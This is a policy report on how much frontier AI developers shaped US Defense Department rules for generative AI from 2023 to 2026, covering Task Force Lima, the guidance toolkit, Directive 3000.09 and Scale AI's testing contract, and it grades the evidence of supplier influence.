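# Frontier AI developers' influence on Pentagon generative AI policy, 2023 to 2026

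## How the Pentagon makes AI rules, and how a supplier's influence can be shown

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in answer to a request. It runs on foundation models, which *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice study, describes as systems that learn from massive datasets and can then do many general tasks. The best-known kind is the language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to decline some requests, which engineers call refusal. The same model can summarize an intelligence report, draft a contract and write software, so almost any military office could use it. The few companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers. Those that matter most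 to the US military are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) had no rules specific to generative AI. Its officials wrote the first ones between 2023 and 2026, while also consulting the frontier developers, buying from them and falling out with one of them. Whether the companies shaped the rules depends partly on what counts as shaping. A company might change policy for the whole department, or only the terms of its own contract, or only the speed at which the department adopts AI. It can have one kind of influence without the others. For example, a developer may win a strict limit in its own agreement that binds nobody else, or persuade generals to buy sooner without changing any safeguards.

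### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

The Secretary of Defense can set AI policy for the whole department with a signed memorandum. The Deputy Secretary approves many of the standing policies and starts new efforts. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of Task Force Lima, a department-wide group on generative AI, as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2023) announced. CDAO led the task force and wrote much of the later guidance, but other offices also issue rules. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The Army, Navy and Air Force write their own training and doctrine and test their own systems. The president can order the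 department to revise a policy, and Congress can legislate.

A supplier can therefore approach many offices, and a meeting with one office is weak evidence that the supplier influenced a document issued by another.

The documents differ in force. A directive is standing policy that binds every part of the department, from the Secretary's own staff to the combatant commands that run operations, until the department reissues or cancels it. It affects companies only indirectly, through what the department asks of them in contracts. A strategy memorandum is an order from the Secretary or the Deputy to subordinates. It is quick to write, and the next Secretary can replace it just as quickly. Guidance, which includes toolkits, advises staff and is compulsory only if a directive, an order or a contract makes it so. A contract clause binds only the two parties who signed the contract.

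Pentagon leaders can drop a testing rule from a directive on their own, but they would need Congress to drop it from a statute, which binds the department no matter who is Secretary. This difference became relevant in 2026, when a Senate bill proposed writing some of the Pentagon's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

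### The five principles of 2020

The department's general rules for AI are older than its dealings with language models. In July 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles. The board took 15 months. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* gives an unusually full account of who took part. Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board for the project, did the writing with members of a board subcommittee. They held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and interviewed others separately.

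Several of those experts worked for companies that would later sell models to the Pentagon, or went on to found one. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later co-founders of Anthropic, attended the sessions, along with staff from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Miles Brundage of OpenAI and two policy staff from Google gave interviews. Critics and outsiders also attended the sessions, including a campaigner against "killer robots" and a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The board said that none of the experts necessarily endorsed the result.

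Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five AI principles in February 2020, covering both combat and non-combat uses. Comparing them with the Defense Innovation Board's October 2019 proposal, *AI Principles*, shows what changed before adoption.

| Principle | The board's proposal, 2019 | The adopted text, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings use appropriate judgment and answer for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Department personnel use appropriate judgment and care; "outcomes" is gone |
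| Equitable | Deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | Deliberate steps to "minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system; methods and data sources are open to audit | "Relevant personnel" understand it; the audit language stays |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with tests of safety, security and robustness across the life cycle | Well-defined uses, with tests of safety, security and effectiveness across the life cycle |
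| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can shut it off if it escalates or misbehaves | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can shut it off if it misbehaves |

Most of the edits make the text slightly less strict. The board had no say in them because it only advises the department, which alone decides what to adopt.

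The principles have no legal force of their own, as Toh and Ayoub point out, though the department can give them some by putting them into directives or contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, tried something similar in 2021 with worksheets on which vendors explained how they met the principles. Its own review a year later found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic facts about how their algorithms worked, and that the department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025. A supplier has a good deal of room to decide what compliance means when the buyer cannot check its answers, regardless of who wrote the principles.

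### Directive 3000.09

The department's rules on autonomous weapons date from 2012, and Hicks approved a revised version in January 2023. The revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), usually called 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

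Both kinds must be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Both kinds must also pass realistic tests, whatever type of contract the department used to buy them. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as human-supervised defenses that intercept incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who directed the policy office responsible for the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

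It is hard to tell how much the senior review has been used. In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever needed it, and in 2023 it declined to confirm whether that was still true, according to Toh and Ayoub. Since 2025 Congress has required the department to report waivers.

For generative AI, what the directive excludes matters more. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. It would therefore apply to a language model inside a drone's targeting software, but not to the same model sorting intelligence for an analyst. That boundary is now in dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, recounts that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The paper proposes treating the whole chain of steps that leads to a strike as a weapon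 system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers updating the definitions enough. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reported that one senator asked the department how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from AI decision aids. A military might use a language model to make such recommendations.

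### Two private documents that can work as policy

Much of what governs a soldier's use of a commercial model is in the department's purchase agreement and the developer's own terms, rather than in the principles or the directive.

A prototype agreement (formally an "other transaction agreement") is a flexible contract for trying out new technology. Congress created it as a pilot program in 1989 to attract partners that did not normally work for the military, such as universities. It is exempt from the laws that promote competition in government contracting. Suppliers do not have to hand over certified cost data, and they have more room to keep their intellectual property. Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. All four frontier developers received a prototype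 agreement in 2025.

The exemptions make these agreements a possible route for influence. An ordinary defense contract contains many standard clauses that the supplier cannot negotiate. In a prototype agreement, the parties negotiate most of the terms, so a supplier with a product the department badly wants can ask for its own. If people across the department then use the product, the agreed terms apply to them too.

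A usage policy is a developer's list of things its customers may not do with its models. Commercial customers accept it when they sign up, and the developer can enforce it with refusals and filters. If a classified network carries only one company's model, that company's list determines what analysts on the network can do with generative AI, even though no official signed it as policy. Pentagon leaders came to object to this. Toh and Ayoub quote the department's position that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy the department adopted in January 2026, which requires vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

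Still, neither document is strictly department policy. A limit in one company's agreement ends when the agreement does, and the department can often avoid it by buying from another supplier.

### Four grades of evidence

Companies often take credit for good rules, and critics often blame them for bad ones, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence of influence. This report uses a scale with four grades.

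A trace is "documented" when the text of the rule credits the supplier, or when both parties do. The 2020 principles are an example, although their source was an advisory board, not a company. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense's official release, credits the board's recommendations, and anyone can compare the two texts.

Influence is "probable" when nobody has credited the supplier, but the supplier had a known channel to the people who drafted the rule and the rule's wording matches wording the supplier had already used.

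Influence is graded "possible" when consultation took place and nothing more is known. OpenAI's influence on the 2020 principles gets this grade because its staff took part in the consultation, but no public record ties a phrase in the principles to anything they said. The evidence for Google is slightly stronger but does not reach the next grade. The Defense Innovation Board cited an essay by the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when discussing the "governable" principle. The citation shows that the drafters knew the essay, but not whether they would have written the principle differently without it.

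"None found" means the record shows no link. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 has this grade for influence by the frontier developers. The Pentagon's policy office produced it, it names no developer, and only federal employees and service members may sit on the working group that supports its weapon reviews. One paragraph is graded "possible" instead, because it restates the five principles of 2020, which have that grade.

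Two errors can make a trace look stronger than it is. The first is to overlook a common source, when the supplier's text and the Pentagon's text match because both copied something older. This is a frequent problem in AI ethics. By 2019 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and several governments had all published principles, and the board's drafters surveyed them before writing their own. The older source can also be the Pentagon's own text. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 already contained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so a company that proposes those words in 2026 is repeating the department's own language.

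The other error is to mistake a coincidence of interest for influence, when the supplier asked for something that officials wanted anyway. Toh and Ayoub quote Palantir's chief technology officer on the damage done by excessive regulation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on weapons buying that is "unacceptably slow". Hegseth then ordered faster buying. They argue that the industry's framing contributed to this push, and it may have. But a Secretary who already wanted speed would probably have given much the same order without it.

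The grades measure the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The evidence is also uneven, because public comments are on record, while procurement databases give few details of what contracts contain and omit classified contracts entirely. "None found" is therefore weaker evidence of no influence for a contract than for a published directive.

### An invented clause, put to the test

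In a made-up example, a toolkit contains this clause: "A language model that states a quantity in a supply order must display the source passage beside it." Six months earlier, in response to a request for comments from the office that wrote the toolkit, a developer called Company N had recommended that models "display the source passage beside every quantity".

Company N now claims it wrote the clause. The toolkit credits "industry" in general, and the Pentagon has not commented. One party's claim is not enough to rate the trace "documented", but the channel is known, the wording is nearly identical and the timing fits, so the trace is initially rated "probable".

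The next step is to check whether the rule derives from an earlier one. The "traceable" principle of 2020 already calls for auditable data sources, which explains the general idea but not the specific practice of displaying a passage beside a number. If an old Army supply manual required clerks to note the source document beside each quantity, the match in wording would no longer be evidence of influence. The grade would then drop to "possible", because only the consultation would be left as evidence.

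If instead there were no such manual, but Pentagon auditors had complained about untraceable figures a year before Company N wrote, officials would have had their own reason to want such a rule. Company N would still be the probable source of the wording, but only a possible source of the requirement. Because a toolkit is guidance, the wording binds nobody until a directive, an order or a contract adopts it.

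## Task Force Lima's consultation with industry, 2023 to 2024

Deputy Secretary Hicks signed Task Force Lima's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on August 10, 2023. It gave the task force five objectives: speed up promising projects, join scattered research efforts into one community, evaluate solutions in areas such as training and policy, teach staff to use the technology responsibly, and coordinate the department's dealings with industry, universities, civil society, foreign partners and other agencies. CDAO added that companies and academics would take part as subject matter experts.

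Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, a supply officer by background, led a core team of about 15 people. He worked with Craig Martell, who ran CDAO and had previously headed machine learning at Lyft.

Hicks told the task force to make recommendations "for the relevant policy-making bodies to address"; it could not make rules itself. Anything it proposed had to go through a working council on responsible AI and then CDAO's own council. A company that persuaded Lugo's team would still have needed several other offices to agree.

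The team drafted interim guidance on language models, but suppliers probably had little to do with it. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD's vision* (late September 2023), Lugo said the team had combined guidance from the armed services and federal agencies with its own early lessons. When the article appeared, companies still had almost two weeks to submit written comments. CDAO's leaders approved the draft, but its classification level kept it from circulating widely, so outsiders cannot compare it with anything a company wrote. The grade for supplier influence is "none found".

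### From learning to policy

Lugo divided the work into phases called learn, accelerate and guide, which he described in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. In the learn phase, the team asked offices across the department what they wanted from generative AI and collected about 180 proposed uses. In the accelerate phase, it would work with units already experimenting and gather material for test frameworks, risk assessments and ways to reduce risks. In the guide phase, it would hand all this to CDAO's council, which would decide what became policy.

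Industry's formal role came at the start of the task force's work. CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), a briefing for companies, lists engagement with industry under "learn", as a way to inform future requirements. It lists policies, toolkits and evaluation frameworks separately, under "guide".

Companies could also affect which uses the department tried. By spring 2024 the list of uses had grown to nearly 230, and Lugo's team had begun suggesting uses to other offices, partly based on what it learned in meetings with industry, according to DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*. But Lugo estimated that in about 60% of cases staff were only asking for a chatbot, as Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* reported.

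### What the Pentagon asked

CDAO published its request for information on September 6, 2023, and accepted answers until October 9. Trade publications reported five of its questions.

The first question was whether an organization had a framework for classifying the threats to language models and their vulnerabilities. If so, the organization was to describe it and explain each threat and its risks, according to MeriTalk. In the second question, CDAO sought new methods to detect or reduce the threats that these vulnerabilities pose to users, Edwards (2023) reported in *CDAO Solicits Information on Generative AI*.

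CDAO also asked how organizations made sure the pre-trained models they used internally were accurate, private and robust. Its fourth question was how to fit a model's output into existing work that depends on human judgment, and its fifth was how to cut computing costs and time. Lugo said the request was also meant to gather examples of existing uses and the technical obstacles to them.

Four of the five questions were about safeguards, which gave companies an opportunity to propose some. But a bank or defense contractor that used language models could have answered them just as well as a company that built the models. None of the five was about which military uses a developer would refuse to allow, which the Pentagon and Anthropic later disagreed over.

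CDAO said it would use the answers only for information and planning, and would not pay for them or award a contract. Lugo expected a formal solicitation to follow. Companies therefore had little reason to disclose methods they hoped to sell, and some reason to describe the problem in a way that suited their products.

### Who answered

CDAO's November 2023 briefing lists 103 white papers, but Lugo told DefenseScoop that the task force had received more than 120 responses. He may have been counting more than white papers, since the briefing also lists 266 industry contacts at 122 companies.

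CDAO gave totals but did not name the respondents, and no response from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI is public. OpenAI may have had a reason to avoid attention. Its rules still prohibited military work when the request closed, and it rewrote them in early 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024).

Nearly 250 people attended an industry "challenge day" on September 27, 2023. Lugo noticed that few of the companies there developed generative AI themselves. Many were integrators, which build other companies' models into larger systems.

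CDAO's second request, in the autumn of 2023, is better documented. It asked for ideas for a "maturity model", a scale for deciding whether a language model was good enough for a given military task. CDAO received more than 35 proposals and promised to showcase the best at a symposium in February 2024. *Maturity Model Opening Remarks* (Streilein, 2024) lists nine companies on the agenda for the working session there. John Snow Labs, Parsons and iWorks presented maturity models. Microsoft, Scale AI and Amazon Web Services talked about building language models into working systems, and Blue Halo, Expression and Tenet3 talked about validating the scale.

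No frontier developer is on that list. Microsoft and Amazon came closest, because they sold access to frontier developers' models through their cloud services. They had good reason to want the Pentagon to use those models, though their interests were not identical to the developers'.

One of the proposals, Parsons Corporation's *LLM Maturity Model*, is public. It recommends designing the scale around the AI Risk Management Framework, an older document from NIST, the US government's standards agency. Similar wording in Pentagon policy would therefore prove little about the proposal's influence.

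### "Acceptability conditions"

Officials were fairly clear that they wanted companies to try to meet standards set by the Pentagon. Three days before Hicks signed the founding memo, Martell told the journalist Christiane Amanpour that he liked the science but did not think the products were ready. He said it was up to the department to lay out use cases and "acceptability conditions", meaning how well a model must perform before someone may use it for a given job.

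Lugo explained the acceptability criteria and the maturity model by comparing them to self-driving cars. The criteria are like road conditions, and the maturity model is like a rating of which conditions a car can handle. An AI model might be good enough to summarize personnel rules but not to help plan an operation.

Streilein, then CDAO's chief technology officer, included a calculation by Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute in his symposium slides. It shows why the standard has to vary by task. Suppose a person needs time *h* to do a job alone, the model needs time *m* to produce a response, and the person needs time *v* to check it. If each response is acceptable with probability *p*, and the person keeps trying until one is, the job takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected time is then (*m* + *v*)/*p*, so the model saves time only if *p* is greater than (*m* + *v*)/*h*.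 Johnson's timings give very different thresholds for three tasks.

| Task | Person alone | Model | Checking | Acceptable responses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short computer script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | 11% |
| Summarize 10 pages | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Extract names and other details from a case note | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Over 100%, so it never saves time |

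The data were minimal and came from fairly skilled people, and Johnson noted that time is not the only consideration. Still, the calculation shows how much depends on checking. Martell made the same point to a House subcommittee in March 2024, saying he was "very uncomfortable" with uses where the output was hard to validate. He thought the models were dangerous when they let novices stand in for experts. He also complained of a gap between science and marketing, since some people had claimed the highest level of maturity, level five, when the technology was mostly at level three. Breaking Defense's *'Useful' or 'dangerous'* (2024) reported the testimony, along with Streilein's plan to publish a first version of the maturity model at the end of June. CDAO's published summary of the task force's work does not mention the maturity model.

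Officials were also courting the companies. Martell told the February symposium, "We really need your help" and promised industry more access to government data, according to The Washington Times (2024).

### Findings that favored adoption

The Pentagon released CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* on December 11, 2024. It credits no finding to any company, so no link between a finding and a supplier is graded "documented". No link to a frontier developer can be graded "probable" either, because there is no public submission from one to compare with the text. All four frontier developers are graded "none found" for every finding because none of them appears in CDAO's published account of who took part. Their absence is only weak evidence that they took no part, since CDAO named only a few of the more than one hundred companies in contact with the task force. The grades below are for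 suppliers as a group.

CDAO recommended "ensuring frontier models can be licensed in the DoD domain". Of the recommendations, this one would help frontier developers most directly, but the summary does not explain what stood in the way. The obstacle could have been price, the difficulty of running the models on military networks or the developers' own terms of use. Units running pilots presumably wanted the models too, so the trace of developers' influence is rated "possible".

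CDAO also wanted provisional authorizations for language model services across the main cloud providers. These are security approvals that military offices can rely on instead of each starting a review from scratch. The obvious beneficiaries were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which held the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Two of them had presented at the working session. The trace of industry influence is again rated "possible", and the case is stronger for companies selling cloud services than for those selling only models.

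The summary describes computing power as essential to the whole effort and warns that even the most advanced pilots did not have enough. Suppliers had raised the subject. Amazon's talk at the symposium was about how infrastructure supports language models, and NVIDIA's *Generative AI in the Public Sector* advertises a panel with task force representatives on acquiring and scaling computing power. But officials could see the shortage for themselves. Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, was already working with the department's chief information officer on what the models would require, as Washington Technology's *DOD's generative AI task force will help set guardrails for broader use* (2024) reported in July. Suppliers' influence on this finding is "possible", but the finding can be explained without it.

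The recommendation to rely on commercial solutions, and limit the department's own research to cases where they are "insufficient for military tasks", may be the most consequential. In September 2023 Lugo had said that the department had not decided whether to build its own models. By February 2024 Martell preferred to pay industry for them because he thought businesses would always be at the cutting edge. The department therefore decided to buy models while it was consulting companies that stood to gain. Those companies could have influenced the decision, but Martell had spent time in the industry and may not have needed persuading.

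### Findings on limits

The summary also gives hallucination, lack of explainability, security vulnerabilities and limited testing techniques as reasons to restrict where the department deploys generative AI. It says leaders should use the technology only where it is well suited, and users should understand its limits before relying on it in safety-critical work.

The summary's warning about hallucination did not originate with suppliers, so its grade is "none found". Lugo had used hallucination as his main example of a gap that industry needed to fix in September 2023, before the request for information closed. Supplier influence is more likely in a more hopeful sentence elsewhere in the summary, which says that commercial development is already beginning to address shortfalls such as hallucination. Nine months earlier, Martell had told Congress that it was an open question whether hallucination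 would ever go away. Companies had an interest in the more optimistic view, but the models had also improved in the meantime, so the grade for this sentence is only "possible".

The department had its own evidence on the limits of testing. Streilein's slides describe an experiment with SelfCheckGPT, a method that asks a model the same question repeatedly and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of hallucination. Human experts rated the accuracy of the same responses. One version of the automatic score had almost no relationship to their ratings, and the other had none. Officials therefore had good reason to call testing techniques limited without hearing it from a company. Suppliers may have contributed to the proposed remedies, because the maturity model session was largely about measurement and MeriTalk reported that CDAO sent industry another, separate request on testing in June 2024.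 The trace is "none found" for the judgment that testing techniques are limited and "possible" for the remedies.

The consultation fits the findings best on security, because the request's first two questions were about threats and how to counter them. CDAO concluded that the cybersecurity problems of generative AI were changing faster than the department's approval process for networks. It also recommended working with industry on security solutions that start-ups and smaller vendors could afford. Small companies are the most likely to have asked for this, and the recommendation's link to them is rated "possible".

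Other security concerns were specific to the military. One was classification by aggregation, where a model combines harmless facts into something secret. Another was that staff might paste sensitive information into public chatbots. The Pentagon had been warning its offices against that since at least September 2023, so the grade for supplier influence here is "none found".

### The unpublished report

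The summary condenses what Plumb called a "detailed report", according to AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell*. The department has not made the full report public. As of July 2026, CDAO's web page on the successor group, *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, still offered only the executive summary.

This makes it hard to improve on any of the grades. The full report might show which companies the team relied on, what evidence supported each recommendation and whether anyone disagreed. It might equally show that the white papers hardly mattered.

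Little is known about the months before publication either. From August 2024, Pentagon spokespeople stopped granting interviews about the task force's progress. DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl* (2024) reported that in October a spokesperson said CDAO was reviewing the findings so that the department's investments and pilots would fit President Biden's new national security memorandum on AI. The published summary quotes that memorandum on the importance of language models, so some of the enthusiasm for adoption may have come from the White House rather than the task force or its suppliers.

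### Closure and the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

Plumb closed the task force on the day the summary came out, saying it had finished in 12 months of a planned 18. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) pointed out that on the original schedule the task force's recommendations would have arrived in early 2025, after Plumb and the other Biden appointees had left office. Finishing early allowed the appointees to start the follow-up themselves.

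CDAO listed eight continuing tasks and made itself the lead office for all of them, with others in support. One task was to keep building and harmonizing "guidelines, guardrails, frameworks, and policies", including its generative AI toolkit.

The task force's main successor was the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit to speed up AI adoption. According to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, the cell would find and test promising tools, then buy the ones that proved useful enough for wider use. It started with 15 areas of use that the task force had identified, including operational planning, cyber operations and health records.

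In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, Plumb said that companies were making their models more reliable, but that the department needed its own reliability standards, which would vary by use. The pilots were supposed to help develop those standards.

The cell started with $100 million. It set aside $40 million for small and non-traditional companies, about 400 of which had applied, and $35 million for four pilots of frontier models, two for military operations and two for office work. It planned to spend $5 million on experiments with users in the combatant commands. The remaining $20 million would pay for computing power and "sandboxes", closed environments for testing new tools. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would each run a sandbox.

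## The 2024 guidance toolkit and the tests for language models

CDAO wrote its main rules for generative AI while Task Force Lima was still at work. In the fall of 2023, Pentagon leaders sent interim guidance to every part of the department, according to DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. Offices had to document and reduce the risks of their projects, and staff had to limit what they typed into the tools. A spokesperson said the task force would follow up with more detailed guidance.

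The follow-up was probably a CDAO memorandum of July 12, 2024, called *DoD Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. On December 11, the day it released the task force's summary, CDAO launched a toolkit to put the memo into practice. A company that advised CDAO in the autumn of 2024 could therefore have affected the toolkit but not the memo.

### What the toolkit adds to the memo

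The memo advises military offices on how to address the risks of generative AI before they cause problems. Its scope includes chatbots, image generators and neural radiance fields, which build three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

CDAO released the first of the toolkit's two versions, the Responsible AI Toolkit, in November 2023 as a website of questions and tools for any kind of AI project. FedTech (2025) describes it as a way for developers to prove to their leaders that a system is responsible, with help on tasks such as finding useful data and flagging bias. Its central assessment, SHIELD, takes a team through six groups of activities: identifying the ethical and technical issues that apply, turning them into measurable requirements, making improvements, evaluating the result, keeping records, and monitoring the system once it is in use.

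The second version, the GenAI Toolkit, keeps this structure and much of the content. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) lists the changes: new or reworded questions for each stage of a project, 33 additional tools, and a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether it needs generative AI. CDAO called the toolkit a technical resource for a "federated approach", which in practice means each armed service writes its own rules and can borrow from CDAO's. Plumb presented it mainly as a way to deploy new tools quickly, because commanders and troops would not use tools they did not trust.

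### How a team would follow the rules

*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a good example of the federated approach. It appeared a week before the GenAI Toolkit and cites both the July memo and the 2023 toolkit. The steps below combine the Marine Corps guidance with CDAO's prescreening guide.

Suppose a logistics unit wants a chatbot that answers mechanics' questions about vehicle manuals. The unit first asks whether an ordinary search tool would do the job. If not, it registers the pilot with the Marine Corps' data office on an approved form. Before building or fine-tuning a model, it sets up a process to record the source and version of its training data. It also needs an official's security approval to train a model on government data.

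The team then tests the chatbot in a controlled environment and retests it periodically. The team may also have to add "system-level guardrails" (protections around the model rather than inside it). Mechanics must be able to tell when an answer comes from generative AI and must be free to reject it. They are told to "distrust and verify all outputs", are responsible for any output they accept, and label documents that contain it. Their commanders can impose further controls, but the Marine Corps discourages them from banning generative AI.

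The Marine Corps requires repeated tests because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If a chatbot gets a certain question wrong 5% of the time, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance of at least one wrong answer in *n* independent tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so the tester has to ask the question 59 times to have a 95% chance of catching the problem. Any careful engineer could work this out, so the rule need not have come from a supplier.

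### NIST's generative AI profile as a common source

CDAO says it built the toolkit on "other proven RAI frameworks, assessments, and toolkits". FedTech lists the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets and work by NIST among the sources of the 2023 version. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

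In July 2024 NIST added a generative AI profile, a supplement that applies the framework to models such as ChatGPT. It describes 12 risks, including data privacy, information security, harmful bias and "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. It suggests just over 200 actions to address them, such as recording where data came from and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The profile therefore already contains much of what a company might recommend to the Pentagon.

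NIST published the final profile on July 26, two weeks after CDAO's memo, so the memo could have drawn only on the draft NIST released for comment in April. The December toolkit came out late enough to draw on the final text.

Suppliers could also have influenced Pentagon practice through NIST, without speaking to the Pentagon. NIST drew on a public working group of more than 2,500 members, which companies could join, and anyone could comment on the April draft. But NIST had many contributors, and the opportunity to comment does not show that any one of them influenced a particular Pentagon rule. The grade for frontier developers' influence through NIST is "possible".

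The Marine Corps guidance lists 41 references, including the NIST framework and the profile, and credits each one to a government body. One entry, a set of slides on securing language models, may be an outside speaker's talk, because the file's address on NIST's website includes the name Nick Hamilton. The guidance does not cite the slides for any particular rule, but its citations are unreliable. The sentence on system-level guardrails cites the toolkit as reference "e", but in the list "e" is the department's 2022 strategy for responsible AI and the toolkit is "k".

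### The June 2024 request on testing

On June 19, 2024, CDAO asked outsiders for help with gaps in the department's ability to test, evaluate and assure foundation models, MeriTalk's Lisbeth Perez reported. Respondents had to identify a gap, provide evidence that existing methods fell short, explain how the shortfall affected the department's adoption of generative AI, and propose a solution.

This request was more demanding than the one Task Force Lima had issued in 2023, because it asked for evidence as well as opinions. It also gave respondents a reason to describe poor testing as an obstacle to adoption, though poor testing can also lead an office to adopt a tool it should have rejected. A company that sold testing software had an interest in finding a gap that its own product would fill.

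CDAO set a July 13 deadline for answers to the request, one day after the date of its guardrails memo. Early answers could in theory have reached the drafters, but the memo needed internal approval and was presumably close to final by then. The grade for the request's influence on the memo is "none found".

The answers could have influenced later work. CDAO intended to use them to set requirements and decide on future investments, according to ExecutiveGov, but ruled out awarding contracts based on the request. The GenAI Toolkit, with its 33 new tools, appeared five months after the deadline. None of the answers are public, so their wording can't be compared with the toolkit's, and the grade for this link is "possible".

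### Scale AI's test framework

One supplier, Scale AI of San Francisco, had a much more direct role in testing. In February 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that CDAO had given the company a one-year contract to produce a trustworthy way to test language models for military planning and decision-making. Scale sells training data to model developers and also sells testing. It is not a frontier developer, so evidence of its influence does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had any.

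Scale's main task was to write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Well-known benchmarks at the time dealt largely with academic subjects, programming and general knowledge. A model could do well on them and still be bad at organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write to review an exercise or operation. Scale gave this as an example of a task its new test sets would cover. Scale would also measure models' performance and give military users real-time feedback.

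In its announcement, carried by Business Wire, Scale said it would build the benchmarks into its own testing platform and support CDAO's testing strategy. It added that the work would help the department "mature its T&E [test and evaluation] policies." Suppliers rarely say in public that they expect to affect policy, as Scale did here, but the announcement is Scale's own account of work that had barely started.

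The published documents contain little evidence that Scale influenced department-wide testing policy. CDAO issued a *Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models Framework* in April 2024, but Scale was then only two months into its contract, and the framework's title refers to AI models in general. Neither the task force's summary nor the announcement of the GenAI Toolkit mentions Scale. The summary came out ten months into the contract and still listed limited testing techniques among the technology's problems. The grade for this influence is "possible". It would be "probable" if a later CDAO guide used Scale's categories or scoring rules.

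Scale could have had a practical effect even without that, because whoever writes the questions and scoring rules strongly influences which models look good enough to buy. If, for example, a benchmark for after-action reports rewards fluent summaries but doesn't penalize omitting a casualty, offices that rely on the scores will tend to choose fluent models, even though no policy requires them to.

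Scale also had a potential conflict of interest because it had other business with the department. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025) lists a $250 million purchasing agreement from 2022 and names Scale among the companies in Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit program that brings generative AI and AI agents into operational planning. Scale was therefore helping to design tests for a kind of product that it also helped to supply. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale. These ties would be a reason for the department to have someone else check the benchmarks, though they don't show that the benchmarks were biased.

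The department did pay for some independent work. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), presented at a Pentagon-sponsored symposium in May 2025, describes a project funded by the department's operational test office and its research office. The project follows the tradition of designed experiments, in which testers decide in advance which conditions to vary and run enough trials to state how confident they are in the result. With a language model, they might vary document length or question wording. They might also check for sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user who is wrong, or for the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Any testing practices the department adopts from this work would not have originated with a supplier.

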